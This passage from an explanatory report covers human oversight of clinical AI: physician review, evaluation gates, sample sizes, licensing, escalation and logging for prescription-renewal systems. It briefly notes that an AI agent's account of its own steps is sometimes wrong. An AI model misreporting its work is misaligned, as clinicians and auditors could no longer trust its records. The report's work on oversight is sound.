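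### Reviewing a model's consultation

The experiment closest to the review of AI prescribing is Google's test of g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps. A physician later reads both alongside the full transcript and can edit them, approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

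Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career physicians and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted the same interviews as the system, under the same restrictions. The overseeing physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, did not know whether a person or the system had written each draft. Other physicians then rated the diagnoses before and after the edits.

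The overseeing physicians' edits improved the system's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios, made them worse in 13, and did not change the rating in the rest. The same kind of review again helped more with the weaker first drafts, which were those written by people. Edits improved the diagnosis in 20% of the early-career physicians' scenarios and about 17% of the other group's.

Some of the damage may be less serious than it sounds. Reviewers often shortened the system's long notes, for instance by deleting its reasons for the list of possible diagnoses, and a rater could mark down the shorter note even if the patient would have received the same care. But the raters approved of the final decision in only half of the system's cases, and their usual complaint was the editing.

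Physicians also spent around 40% less time on review than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a whole text consultation. The patients were actors and most of the researchers worked for Google, so a clinic would want to repeat the comparison before relying on it.

### Working out whether review helps

A short calculation can show when review reduces errors. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Two kinds of error are left after review, the ones she missed and the ones she introduced:

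error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a clinic handles 10,000 prescription renewals a month, and its physicians catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct renewals. The 60% is invented, though it is close to the rough estimate above for the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial. The result then depends on how good the system was to begin with:

| Wrong before review | Missed by the reviewer | Introduced by the reviewer | Wrong after review |
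|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 200 | 95 | 295 (2.95%) |
| 164 (1.64%) | 66 | 98 | 164 (1.64%) |
| 50 (0.5%) | 20 | about 100 | about 120 (1.2%) |

The physicians remove about two-fifths of the weakest system's errors, but they more than double the number of errors from the strongest system because they wrongly change some of its many correct renewals. Review leaves the number of errors unchanged when *e* equals *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 1.64% here.

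Measured rates can be less favorable to the reviewer. In the mammography experiment, *d* is the share of wrong suggestions for which readers gave the right answer, and *f* is the share of right suggestions for which they gave a wrong one. The very experienced readers had a *d* of 45.5% and an *f* of 17.7%. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the later part of the experiment, their final error rate comes to about 29%, hardly better than the 30% from accepting every suggestion. For the inexperienced readers it comes to about 38%. Radiologists often disagree about these categories, so some of the changes counted as wrong were probably near misses.

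That shows the formula's biggest omission, which is that it ignores severity and counts a needlessly rejected renewal the same as a drug that injures a foetus. In the last row of the table, the physicians prevent 30 errors and introduce about 100, so review would still reduce total harm if the prevented errors were, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as the introduced ones. A difference that large is quite plausible for prescribing. A patient whose renewal is wrongly rejected may only have to make a phone call, although one with no tablets left could come to real harm.

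The formula also treats *d* as fixed, but if Bainbridge is right, it may fall as errors become rarer. If the physicians in the last row caught only 30% of errors instead of 60%, the final error rate would rise to about 1.35%. A clinic could easily miss this, because a reviewer might approve nearly everything either because the system is excellent or because she has stopped reading.

Averages across all cases also hide differences between types of error. A physician may catch almost every wrong dose but almost no overlooked drug interactions, so it could make sense to have her keep checking doses and to use an interaction checker for the rest. She may also notice that the system has started making a new kind of mistake and warn everyone, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

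### Letting the model check the clinician

A model can also check a person's decisions for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool on GPT-4o to do this. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) examined nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of its clinics. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to the tool.

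The tool runs whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts her and requires her to acknowledge it, but she still decides what to do. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in silent mode so researchers could see which alerts it would have shown.

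Independent physicians rated the written records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that the raters found such an error in roughly a third of visits without the tool, leaving many for a second check to catch.

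Part of the measured improvement may reflect better documentation rather than better care, because the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller records, which the raters then judged. Among patients treated with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

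The study's most practical lesson is about ignored alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians who could not see them, although Penda judged the alerts generally good. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in training and showed clinicians how their records compared. It also taught them to document visits as they happened, since an alert is of little use once the patient has left for the pharmacy. After these changes, the number of unresolved alerts fell substantially.

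Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. Among those with access, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

### Losing the skill

Penda's clinicians still had to examine patients and reach their own diagnoses. When a machine does that work, clinicians may lose the skill, as Bainbridge predicted, and become less able to review the machine's output.

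The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy and involves software that highlights possible growths on a video screen, not a language model. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that physicians performed without the software before and after four centres in Poland introduced it. The share in which physicians found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

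The study was observational, so the change may have had other causes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. It also provides little evidence about how quickly anyone would lose the ability to judge a prescription. But if the effect is real, a deployer that measures its reviewers' performance in the first month of a handover cannot assume they will perform as well a year later.

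Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who oversee AI agents regularly do the underlying task without help. In a clinic, a physician might handle a share of prescription renewals from scratch. This takes time, and the more reliable the system, the harder it is to persuade a manager to pay for it. But Bainbridge also noted that the automated systems that least often need a person may need the greatest investment in operator training.

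### Can better design fix review?

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to help reviewers. Most are plausible, but their paper does not test them.

One safeguard is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the model's answer. That should keep the answer from anchoring her. It would also make her agreement with the system more informative, which matters if a clinic wants to use agreement rates to decide whether to give the system more control. But she then does the work twice. Bainbridge described an early experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load. For routine renewals, judging first probably makes sense only for a random share of cases and for the most dangerous ones.

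A deployer can also plant known errors among the real drafts and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The count also gives a rough estimate of *d*. If a physician catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 73%. The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the model makes, which is hard to arrange for mistakes nobody has seen yet.

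Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That objection is weaker but still applies if reviewers know that some drafts are tests. A physician who suspects that every odd-looking renewal is a test may start changing sound ones, which raises *f*. The software must also keep any planted error she approves from reaching the pharmacy.

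The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, and Mitchell and colleagues add enforced breaks and rotation between tasks. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited applies to watching a display on which little happens, so it does not show how many patient records a physician can read properly. A clinic would have to find its own limit, for example by checking whether reviewers catch fewer planted errors late in a shift. Having time to review does not eliminate automation bias, though, as the physicians in Pakistan showed.

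Attempts to help reviewers by showing evidence with the output have had discouraging results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and machines did together. One reason may be that an explanation is also machine output, so it can be wrong and still persuade. The original record is better to show, but reviewers in Google's study had the complete transcript next to the note, and their edits to the diagnosis still did more harm than good.

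*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports the most encouraging result so far, using a different kind of signal. In a randomised trial, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating, which was the average of ratings from three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

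This is direct evidence that the design of review can change how well physicians handle a language model's errors. The trial cannot show which cue produced the effect, but the case-by-case rating may matter more because it helps physicians decide where to look. It also gives them something new to depend on. If all the models miss the same error, the light may be green on a wrong answer, and the physician has more reason than before to accept it. Bainbridge's question about who notices that the alarm has failed applies here too, with three more models to monitor.

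Another option is to divide the task between a person and the model instead of asking the person to approve all of it. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned separate parts of a task to people and machines in advance. The average result of those three was positive but far too uncertain to count as evidence. The idea still makes some sense, because a physician who telephones patients about side effects adds information that the model lacks, while one who rereads the model's summary mostly does not.

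### When a rule assumes that review works

Laws and policies often require human oversight without requiring evidence that the reviewer can do the job. Green (2022) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules can make matters worse. People are largely unable to provide the intended protection, but the appearance of protection makes it easier for an agency to defend a flawed system. The reviewer may also be blamed for the system's errors.

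Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to the agency. It would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could review both before the agency went ahead.

The trials since 2022 mostly support Green's doubts about reviewers, though Penda's results and the traffic-light trial suggest that careful design can achieve more than a pessimist would expect. Green's critique does not justify removing the reviewer and keeping everything else, though deployers could misuse it that way. If a system was acceptable only because a physician would catch its mistakes, and she does not, the clinic no longer has a reason to use it on those patients.

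## What evidence should a system show before it is given more control?

A system should show that it makes few enough serious mistakes when nobody corrects it, tested on enough of the deployer's own cases to rule out luck. Results that include a reviewer's corrections cannot show this, because the handover removes the reviewer.

A deployer can collect the evidence through offline evaluation on old cases, silent mode, prospective review, retrospective review and sampling audits, usually in that order. The later tests put patients at more risk, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from the earlier ones.

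### From old records to live patients

In an offline evaluation, a clinic runs the system on past cases. For blood-pressure renewals, it might take two thousand of last year's requests and compare the system's conclusions with what physicians decided and what later happened to the patients. Nobody's treatment depends on the answers, so the clinic can include many more dangerous cases than it would see in an ordinary month. It can also run each case ten times to see whether the answer changes.

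The test cases should come from the clinic itself. Alon Bergman, a fellow at Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, told the institute that health systems should treat local validation as "nonnegotiable". He cited the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals of a life-threatening reaction to infection, as an example of how a vendor's good results may not carry over to a hospital's own patients.

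Published studies rarely come close to this standard. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites a review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 language model evaluations. Only 5% of the evaluations used data from real patient care, and prescriptions made up 0.2% of the tasks. Older kinds of medical AI have a similar problem. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, examined 150 publications on AI for joint replacement and found 27 that tested a finished model on outside data without adjusting the model first. Twelve of these were about the same commercial product.

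Even a good offline test cannot measure how well a system interviews patients, because old records contain only the answers to questions that a clinician chose to ask. The records may also be out of date.

Silent mode deals with the second problem. The system runs on current cases, but clinicians do not see its output, so it cannot affect care. *The silent trial* describes a model meant to detect obstructed kidneys in infants. On the original data its AUC was 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of ranking a random infant with the condition above a random infant without it. In silent mode the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The researchers found that the new infants differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the hospital had changed its image format. After they corrected for this, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

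That model was not a language model, but a renewal system could fail for equally mundane reasons, such as a new layout for laboratory results. Silent mode also shows the clinic what a physician decides without seeing the system's conclusion, which no later test does by default.

There is no agreed length for silent mode. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial at a children's hospital, in which a model predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance for such trials and wide variation in how researchers report them. A vendor's statement that its product "passed silent mode" therefore means little without details of the trial. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic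 research‐Part 4* sets a stricter standard than most. It calls for checks for bias across patient groups and deliberate attempts to make the system fail on difficult inputs before it leaves silent mode.

Prospective review is the first test in which the system questions patients itself. A physician checks its conclusion before anything reaches the pharmacy. The clinic can learn whether patients understand the questions, whether they leave out things they would have told a nurse, and whether the physician has time to read what the system writes. The clinic still cannot see what the system's mistakes would lead to, because the physician stops the ones she notices.

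With retrospective review, the physician reads the case after the prescription has gone out. She may now see consequences, such as a pharmacist's query or a patient who comes back dizzy. This is also the first test in which a mistake she would have caught can harm someone, so the delay before her review matters a great deal. A patient with the wrong tablets has probably taken one or two if she reads the case the next morning, but thirty if she reads it after a month.

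A sampling audit covers only a share of past decisions, so it requires little enough work to continue for years. It can reveal slow changes that a few intensive weeks would miss. But it begins after the system has received most of its new control, which is too late to justify the handover, though it can help to justify keeping the arrangement.

### Writing the gate

Cheng and colleagues want progress between stages to depend on "demonstrated reliability", but this criterion includes no number, so no system could clearly fail it. A usable criterion is specific enough that two people who look at the same results will agree on whether the system passed.

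Gathering evidence starts with defining a narrow task. "Prescription renewals" is too broad, but a clinic can test "unchanged renewals of four named blood-pressure drugs for adults with a reading in the past six months". Evidence from one task should not justify giving the system control of another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes a proposal from Doctronic, the company whose system renews prescriptions in Utah. Doctronic supported the proposal with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. That study supports it only indirectly, because urgent care involves new complaints, while a renewal depends on noticing what has changed in an old one.

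The same study shows why the criteria for giving a system more control must specify the measure in advance. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, while their treatment plans "aligned" in 99.2%. Both figures could be correct, since different diagnoses may call for the same treatment, such as rest and fluids. But a company that can choose between the measures after seeing the results will naturally prefer the one with the higher figure.

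Concordance, the share of cases in which the reviewer agrees with the system, also treats all disagreements alike. A test for giving a system more control over prescribing needs a separate count of serious errors, using a definition that everyone accepts before the test begins. Doctronic has graded its disagreements by medical risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This grading is more informative than a single percentage, though it would be more credible if an outsider did it.

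A threshold should be stated with the number of cases it applies to, because 98% of 50 cases is much weaker evidence than 98% of 1,000. Doctronic's proposal lists concordance among its benchmarks but gives no figure for it. A later Utah agreement with another company, Legion Health, requires more than 98% concordance on 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

The clinic should have rules for stopping the test, whether the results are bad or good. It might pause the test after any serious error and end it early if disagreements pass the limit. It should also fix the test's length in advance, so that nobody can declare success early after a run of good results. The clinic should also specify which software changes require a return to an earlier test. In a commentary on Utah's pilot, reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle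 Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the original scrutiny again.

Finally, someone other than the vendor has to decide whether the system passed. Bressman (2026) complains in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that companies are beginning to define their own benchmarks and persuade regulators to accept them. Utah's first published results came from Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A clinic that expects to save money on reviewers is not fully neutral either. The safest arrangement is for an outside body to choose the cases, hold the correct answers and sign the decision, with the vendor supplying only the data.

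### How many cases are enough?

Suppose that reviewers check *n* cases and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system handles 100 cases without a serious error, its rate of serious errors is probably below 3%. After 250 clean cases the rate is probably below 1.2%, and after 1,000 it is probably below 0.3%. At a clinic with 10,000 renewals a month, a rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious errors a month. The clinic would need about 30,000 clean cases to conclude that the rate is probably below one in 10,000.

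The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, as in the earlier example of an invented clinic, the limit rises to about 5/*n*. Then 250 cases in which reviewers found no serious errors show only that the rate is below 2%.

Concordance needs a slightly longer calculation, because some disagreement is normal. Suppose a clinic wants to be 95% confident that true concordance is at least 95%. It can start from a system that only just falls short, with a true disagreement rate of 5%, and ask how often that system would produce *k* or fewer disagreements by luck. The binomial distribution gives the answer:

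P(*k* or fewer) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. In 250 cases, a system with a true concordance of 95% would average 12.5 disagreements. The chance of six or fewer is 3.1%, and the chance of seven or fewer is 6.5%. The clinic can therefore allow at most six, an observed concordance of at least 97.6%. If it accepted twelve because 238 out of 250 is just over 95%, the true concordance could plausibly be as low as 92%.

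| Cases | Highest plausible rate of serious errors if there were none | Most disagreements allowed to show 95% concordance | Chance of passing for a system with true concordance of 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 | 19% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 6 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 38 | 94% |

Vendors also have a reason to want larger tests, as the last column shows. A system that truly agrees with physicians 97% of the time is good enough to pass, but it will usually fail a test of 250 cases.

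A vendor whose system fails will reasonably want to adjust it and try again, but repeated attempts weaken the gate. A system with a true concordance of exactly 95% has a 3.1% chance of passing one test of 250 cases. With five attempts on fresh cases, its chance of passing at least once is about 15%, even if none of the adjustments improves it. Whoever sets the gate can limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter each time.

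All of these figures assume that the result of one case doesn't help predict the result of the next, but real requests come in clusters. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost at once to renew a second or third medicine. Three renewals for a patient with kidney disease may all depend on whether the system has understood the disease, so it may get all three wrong for the same reason, and three correct answers are partly repeated evidence of the same understanding. A thousand requests from 400 patients therefore provide less evidence than a thousand requests from a thousand patients.

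### What agreement can hide

The reviewer has usually seen the system's answer before she gives her own, so automation bias can raise their rate of agreement without the system getting any better. Blinded double reading guards against this by having two physicians judge the same case separately, without seeing each other's answers or the system's. The rate at which the physicians agree with each other also provides a baseline for judging the system. If two physicians agree on 92% of renewals and a reviewer who sees the system's answers agrees with 98% of them, she may be deferring to the system. If her agreement falls to 90% once the clinic hides the answers, she was probably deferring when she could see them.

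Blinding does not help when the physician and the system rely on the same faulty information. TechTarget reports that reviewing physicians in Utah used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a system never asks about pregnancy, the physician may not learn of it either, and the clinic records their agreement as a success. Finding such errors requires another source of information, such as the patient's existing health record or a fresh history taken by phone from a random sample of patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to existing health records.

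Easy cases can also swamp the difficult ones. Imagine that 950 of 1,000 requests are fine and a careful physician would refuse the other 50. A program that approved everything, without reading a word, would reach 95% concordance and miss every dangerous case. Statisticians can correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement to be expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

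If a program approves every request and the physician approves 95% of them, the two will agree 95% of the time by chance alone, so κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is zero. A simpler safeguard is to report agreement on approvals and refusals separately, as Utah's draft agreement with Doctronic requires. The results then look less impressive, since even a system that correctly refused all 50 dangerous requests it received could have a true miss rate of nearly 6%.

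An overall figure can also hide poor performance on small groups of patients. If a system agrees with physicians on 99% of 900 requests in English and 85% of 100 requests in Spanish, its overall agreement is 97.6%, and it passes the 1,000-case gate comfortably. Setting a pass mark for each group helps, but if the test includes only 20 patients from a group, the system could have a true error rate of up to 14% for that group and still plausibly make no errors in the test. A clinic could recruit more patients from such groups, or leave them out of the handover until it has enough evidence.

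If a second physician reviews only the cases where the first disagreed with the system, concordance can rise after the test but cannot fall. In Utah, this kind of review raised agreement from 91% to 97%. A second opinion seems fair because the first physician may be wrong, but the second might also have objected to some of the approvals that the first let through. The fair method is to give the second physician a mixture of agreements and disagreements, without telling her which is which or what anyone else decided.

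### Patient outcomes and randomised trials

Perfect agreement with physicians would show only that the system makes the same decisions they do, and physicians sometimes renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets out of habit. The outcomes that matter to the patient are controlled blood pressure, an uninterrupted supply of tablets and staying out of hospital.

Patient outcomes can be slow to appear and hard to attribute to a model. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that a measure closely tied to the model's work may matter little to patients, while outcomes that matter a great deal, such as deaths, have many other causes. For prescription renewals, a clinic could track something in between, such as days without medicine or blood pressure after three months. *AI as an intervention* suggests a similar compromise for silent trials, measuring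 an early result known to correlate with the outcome people care about.

A randomised trial deals with other causes of a difference in outcomes by letting chance decide who gets the system. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one of the largest such trials of a clinical language model, run in 16 primary care facilities in Kenya in 2025. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the model and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers saw no sign of harm and concluded that any benefit was probably modest.

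The Kenyan trial is a useful correction to studies that count errors in written records, such as the one at Penda Health, where the benefit looked larger. But it provides little evidence about a handover, because every patient in it still had a clinician. A trial of a handover would have to randomise patients between review and no review, then show that those without review do no worse, within an agreed margin. If treatment fails for 2% of patients and the margin is half a percentage point, the trial needs about 9,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence. A state or a national chain could enrol that many patients quickly, though a single clinic could not.

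Few people are running trials of any kind. In *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*, Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on language models for clinical decisions as early pilots and "few RCTs" (randomised controlled trials), and argue that it does not support routine autonomous use. Their review covers a selection of 80 sources, not the whole literature. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds the largest gap in scientific research support, where it counts 1,390 reports and seven trial-quality studies. It also finds that the uses that leave the most to the model have the least prospective evaluation, whereas a staged handover needs the most evaluation for those uses.

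Existing randomised trials tested old models, with a median age of 21 months, and only half specified which version they used. A vendor can fairly object that a clinic that waits for a trial will get evidence about a product that is no longer sold. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* suggests designing trials so that the model can be replaced. For renewals, researchers would test the whole service, including the rules that send difficult cases to a physician, and each new model would have to pass offline and silent tests before it was added. This seems a sensible compromise, although a replacement model might still fail in ways that the shorter tests miss.

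### The trainee and the licence

Hospitals hand over control in stages when they train doctors. A new resident, a doctor in specialist training, presents each patient to a senior physician before acting. Later she acts first and reports afterwards, and eventually she calls only when she needs help. Her seniors give her this independence task by task, so she may manage blood pressure alone while someone still supervises her in the operating theatre.

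Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed something similar for AI in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how it might work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The system would first pass examinations, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive permission for a limited range of work in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The permission would expire after a year or two unless the authority renewed it.

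The comparison with a trainee is useful for tying trust to particular tasks and observed work, but it is a weaker guide to how much observation is enough. When a resident has handled 250 renewals safely, her seniors have also seen how she thinks, and they have years of experience with people like her, so they can reasonably expect her to pause over a strange case. A language model may handle the same 250 well and then fail on a case that differs in some way no person would find important. A vendor can also replace the model over a weekend, whereas the resident remains the same person. A model's misunderstanding can affect every clinic that uses it, not just one resident's patients.

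A hospital has to assess each resident separately, but one very large assessment of a model can cover all its identical copies. This is a reason to test a model on far more cases than any trainee would see, instead of reusing the number of cases set for people.

A licence would add a public standard to the supervised period. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing clinical AI systems instead of regulating them as medical devices, an approach that has mostly suited software with one narrow function. In Penn LDI's summary, a system would take tests of defined competencies and then complete an AI "residency" at accredited centres. Its licence would list the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could grant the system fewer powers than the licence allowed and withdraw them if results fell below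 a threshold. The system would take updated tests every year, and a board could put it on probation, demand changes or revoke the licence, with a public record of what had gone wrong.

Supporters disagree about the value of a qualifying exam. Bergman would require a system to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. Bressman writes that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark", because a model can excel at test questions and still invent facts, tell users what they want to hear or vary unpredictably in practice. Bressman is right that the exam now excludes few systems. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the supervised period, and it will have all the weaknesses of concordance if that period consists of clinicians approving decisions they have watched the system make.

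In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the licence a "clever thought experiment" and raise practical objections. Someone would still need to examine each model's potential for harm before deployment, so central regulation would probably have to continue. Medical boards know how to judge doctors, but it is unclear whether anyone could build a similar body with enough expertise in AI. The proposal also does not settle who would be responsible for the system's errors.

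Licensing could lower standards if licensing bodies compete for business. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have advanced bills to license autonomous AI healthcare providers. A vendor would have good reason to apply first in the state with the easiest test. Bergman wants Congress to set a national standard of competence and leave the states to regulate supervision and the scope of practice. Until there is a national standard, a clinic considering a licensed system would still have to ask which cases it was tested on, what threshold it had to meet, and who counted the errors.

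## How is the system monitored, and how is control taken back?

A system that has passed its gate can still receive a case it should not decide, and its results can get worse after the test. Deployers need a way to take back control in both situations. Escalation passes a single case to a person and may happen dozens of times a day. Rollback returns the whole system to an earlier, more supervised stage, and a deployer that set its gates well should rarely need it.

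### Passing one case to a person

The simplest way to force an escalation is a hard stop, a fixed rule that blocks the system from acting on a certain kind of case. For blood-pressure prescription renewals, a clinic might block every request from a patient who is pregnant, has an abnormal potassium result or wants a different dose. Ordinary code should enforce these rules, because a language model told to refuse such requests may still occasionally approve one. Even in code, a hard stop can only act on the information it receives, so a pregnant patient's request will go through if the record doesn't mention the pregnancy and the system never asks about it.

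Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested how well fixed rules can control a clinical language model's outputs. Their software checked each output in five ways, including whether it was complete and whether the model had stayed within its authority. The software tried to repair outputs that failed, and if it could not, it withheld them and sent the case to a clinician. Across five models, outputs that broke the rules reached users in at most 6% of cases. When they removed the clinician and let unrepaired outputs go straight to users, the figure ranged from zero to 50%, depending on the model.

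Outputs that passed all the checks could still be unsafe. An emergency physician reviewed 30 of them and rated five as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. The rules did not cover the errors of clinical reasoning in these outputs, such as a misread laboratory result. The study is a preprint that relied on one physician's ratings, and the rate of potentially harmful outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. Even 7% would be alarming for a system that acts alone.

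The affected person should also be able to escalate her case without giving a reason. She may know something that the record lacks, or may not trust the answer. But this only helps with mistakes she can see, and a patient who gets the tablets she asked for has little reason to suspect a mistake.

Too much escalation is also a problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency sees possible safety concerns in tools that escalate too little and in tools that escalate too much. A renewal system that refers every patient with a mild headache to a physician delays care for the patients who need her.

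Someone also has to be available to take the case. A physician who reviewed the 20 intercepted outputs for Wu and colleagues found that none was harmful, but all lacked critical information, because the software had replaced the model's answer with advice to consult a provider. That advice may be good enough during office hours, when a provider can be reached. But if a therapy chatbot escalates a mention of suicide at midnight to an inbox that nobody opens until nine, the patient waits at least nine hours for a person to respond.

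### Choosing a confidence threshold

Many risky cases match no existing rule. A deployer can try to catch them by giving each case a confidence score and escalating those that score below a threshold. Two measures describe the result: coverage, which is the share of cases the system handles alone, and the error rate among those cases.

In an invented example, a clinic receives 1,000 renewal requests and the system would get 30 of them wrong. The errors are more common among requests with low scores.

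| Lowest score for acting alone | Coverage | Errors among automated cases | Error rate among automated cases | Cases sent to a physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 1,000 (100%) | 30 | 3% | 0 |
| 80 | 900 (90%) | 15 | 1.7% | 100 |
| 90 | 700 (70%) | 7 | 1% | 300 |
| 95 | 500 (50%) | 3 | 0.6% | 500 |

Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but also lowers coverage, with diminishing returns. The first 100 cases sent to a physician contain 15 errors, while the last 200 contain four. If she catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 1% of correct renewals, as in the earlier calculation, her review of those 200 cases removes two or three errors and introduces about two. At two minutes per case, the review also takes her nearly seven hours. The clinic may do better with a threshold of 90 and a hard stop for the most dangerous drugs.

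The threshold works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores. If the 30 errors were spread evenly across the scores, sending half of the cases to a physician would leave 15 errors among the other 500, and the error rate would still be 3%.

The easiest score to obtain is the model's stated confidence. But the model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its text, and the number cannot reflect a question the model omitted. Wu and colleagues provide some further reason for doubt, although they tested a separate model-based critic for sorting outputs, not stated confidence. The critic's AUC was 0.632, where 0.5 is chance, below the researchers' modest target of 0.70.

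FDA apparently takes the problem seriously, since Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists calibration among the proposed tests for generative AI devices. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. For a threshold, calibration matters less than whether wrong answers score lower than right ones. If they do, a model that is right 95% of the time at a stated confidence of 80% can still be useful. A clinic can check the scores during silent mode by grouping cases by score and counting the errors in each group. Without such a check, it has no good reason to use stated confidence to decide which patients a physician sees.

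### What to record and what to watch

After an error, the clinic must be able to reconstruct what happened. For each renewal, the log should contain the patient's answers, the parts of her record the system retrieved, each tool's result, the output and its score, any hard stop, and what a person did if the case was escalated. It should also identify the exact version of the model, its instructions and its safety rules, since any of them can change. The surrounding software should write this log, because an agent's account of its own steps is sometimes wrong.

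A clinic can then track coverage, the reasons for escalation, how long escalated patients wait, the errors auditors find, and later events such as pharmacists' queries and hospital admissions. Some of these measures are easy to misread. If escalations fall from 20% to 12% after an update, the system may have become more capable, or it may have started missing dangerous cases. A manager under pressure to save physicians' time will be tempted to accept the first explanation, so an auditor should check the cases that would have gone to a physician before the update.

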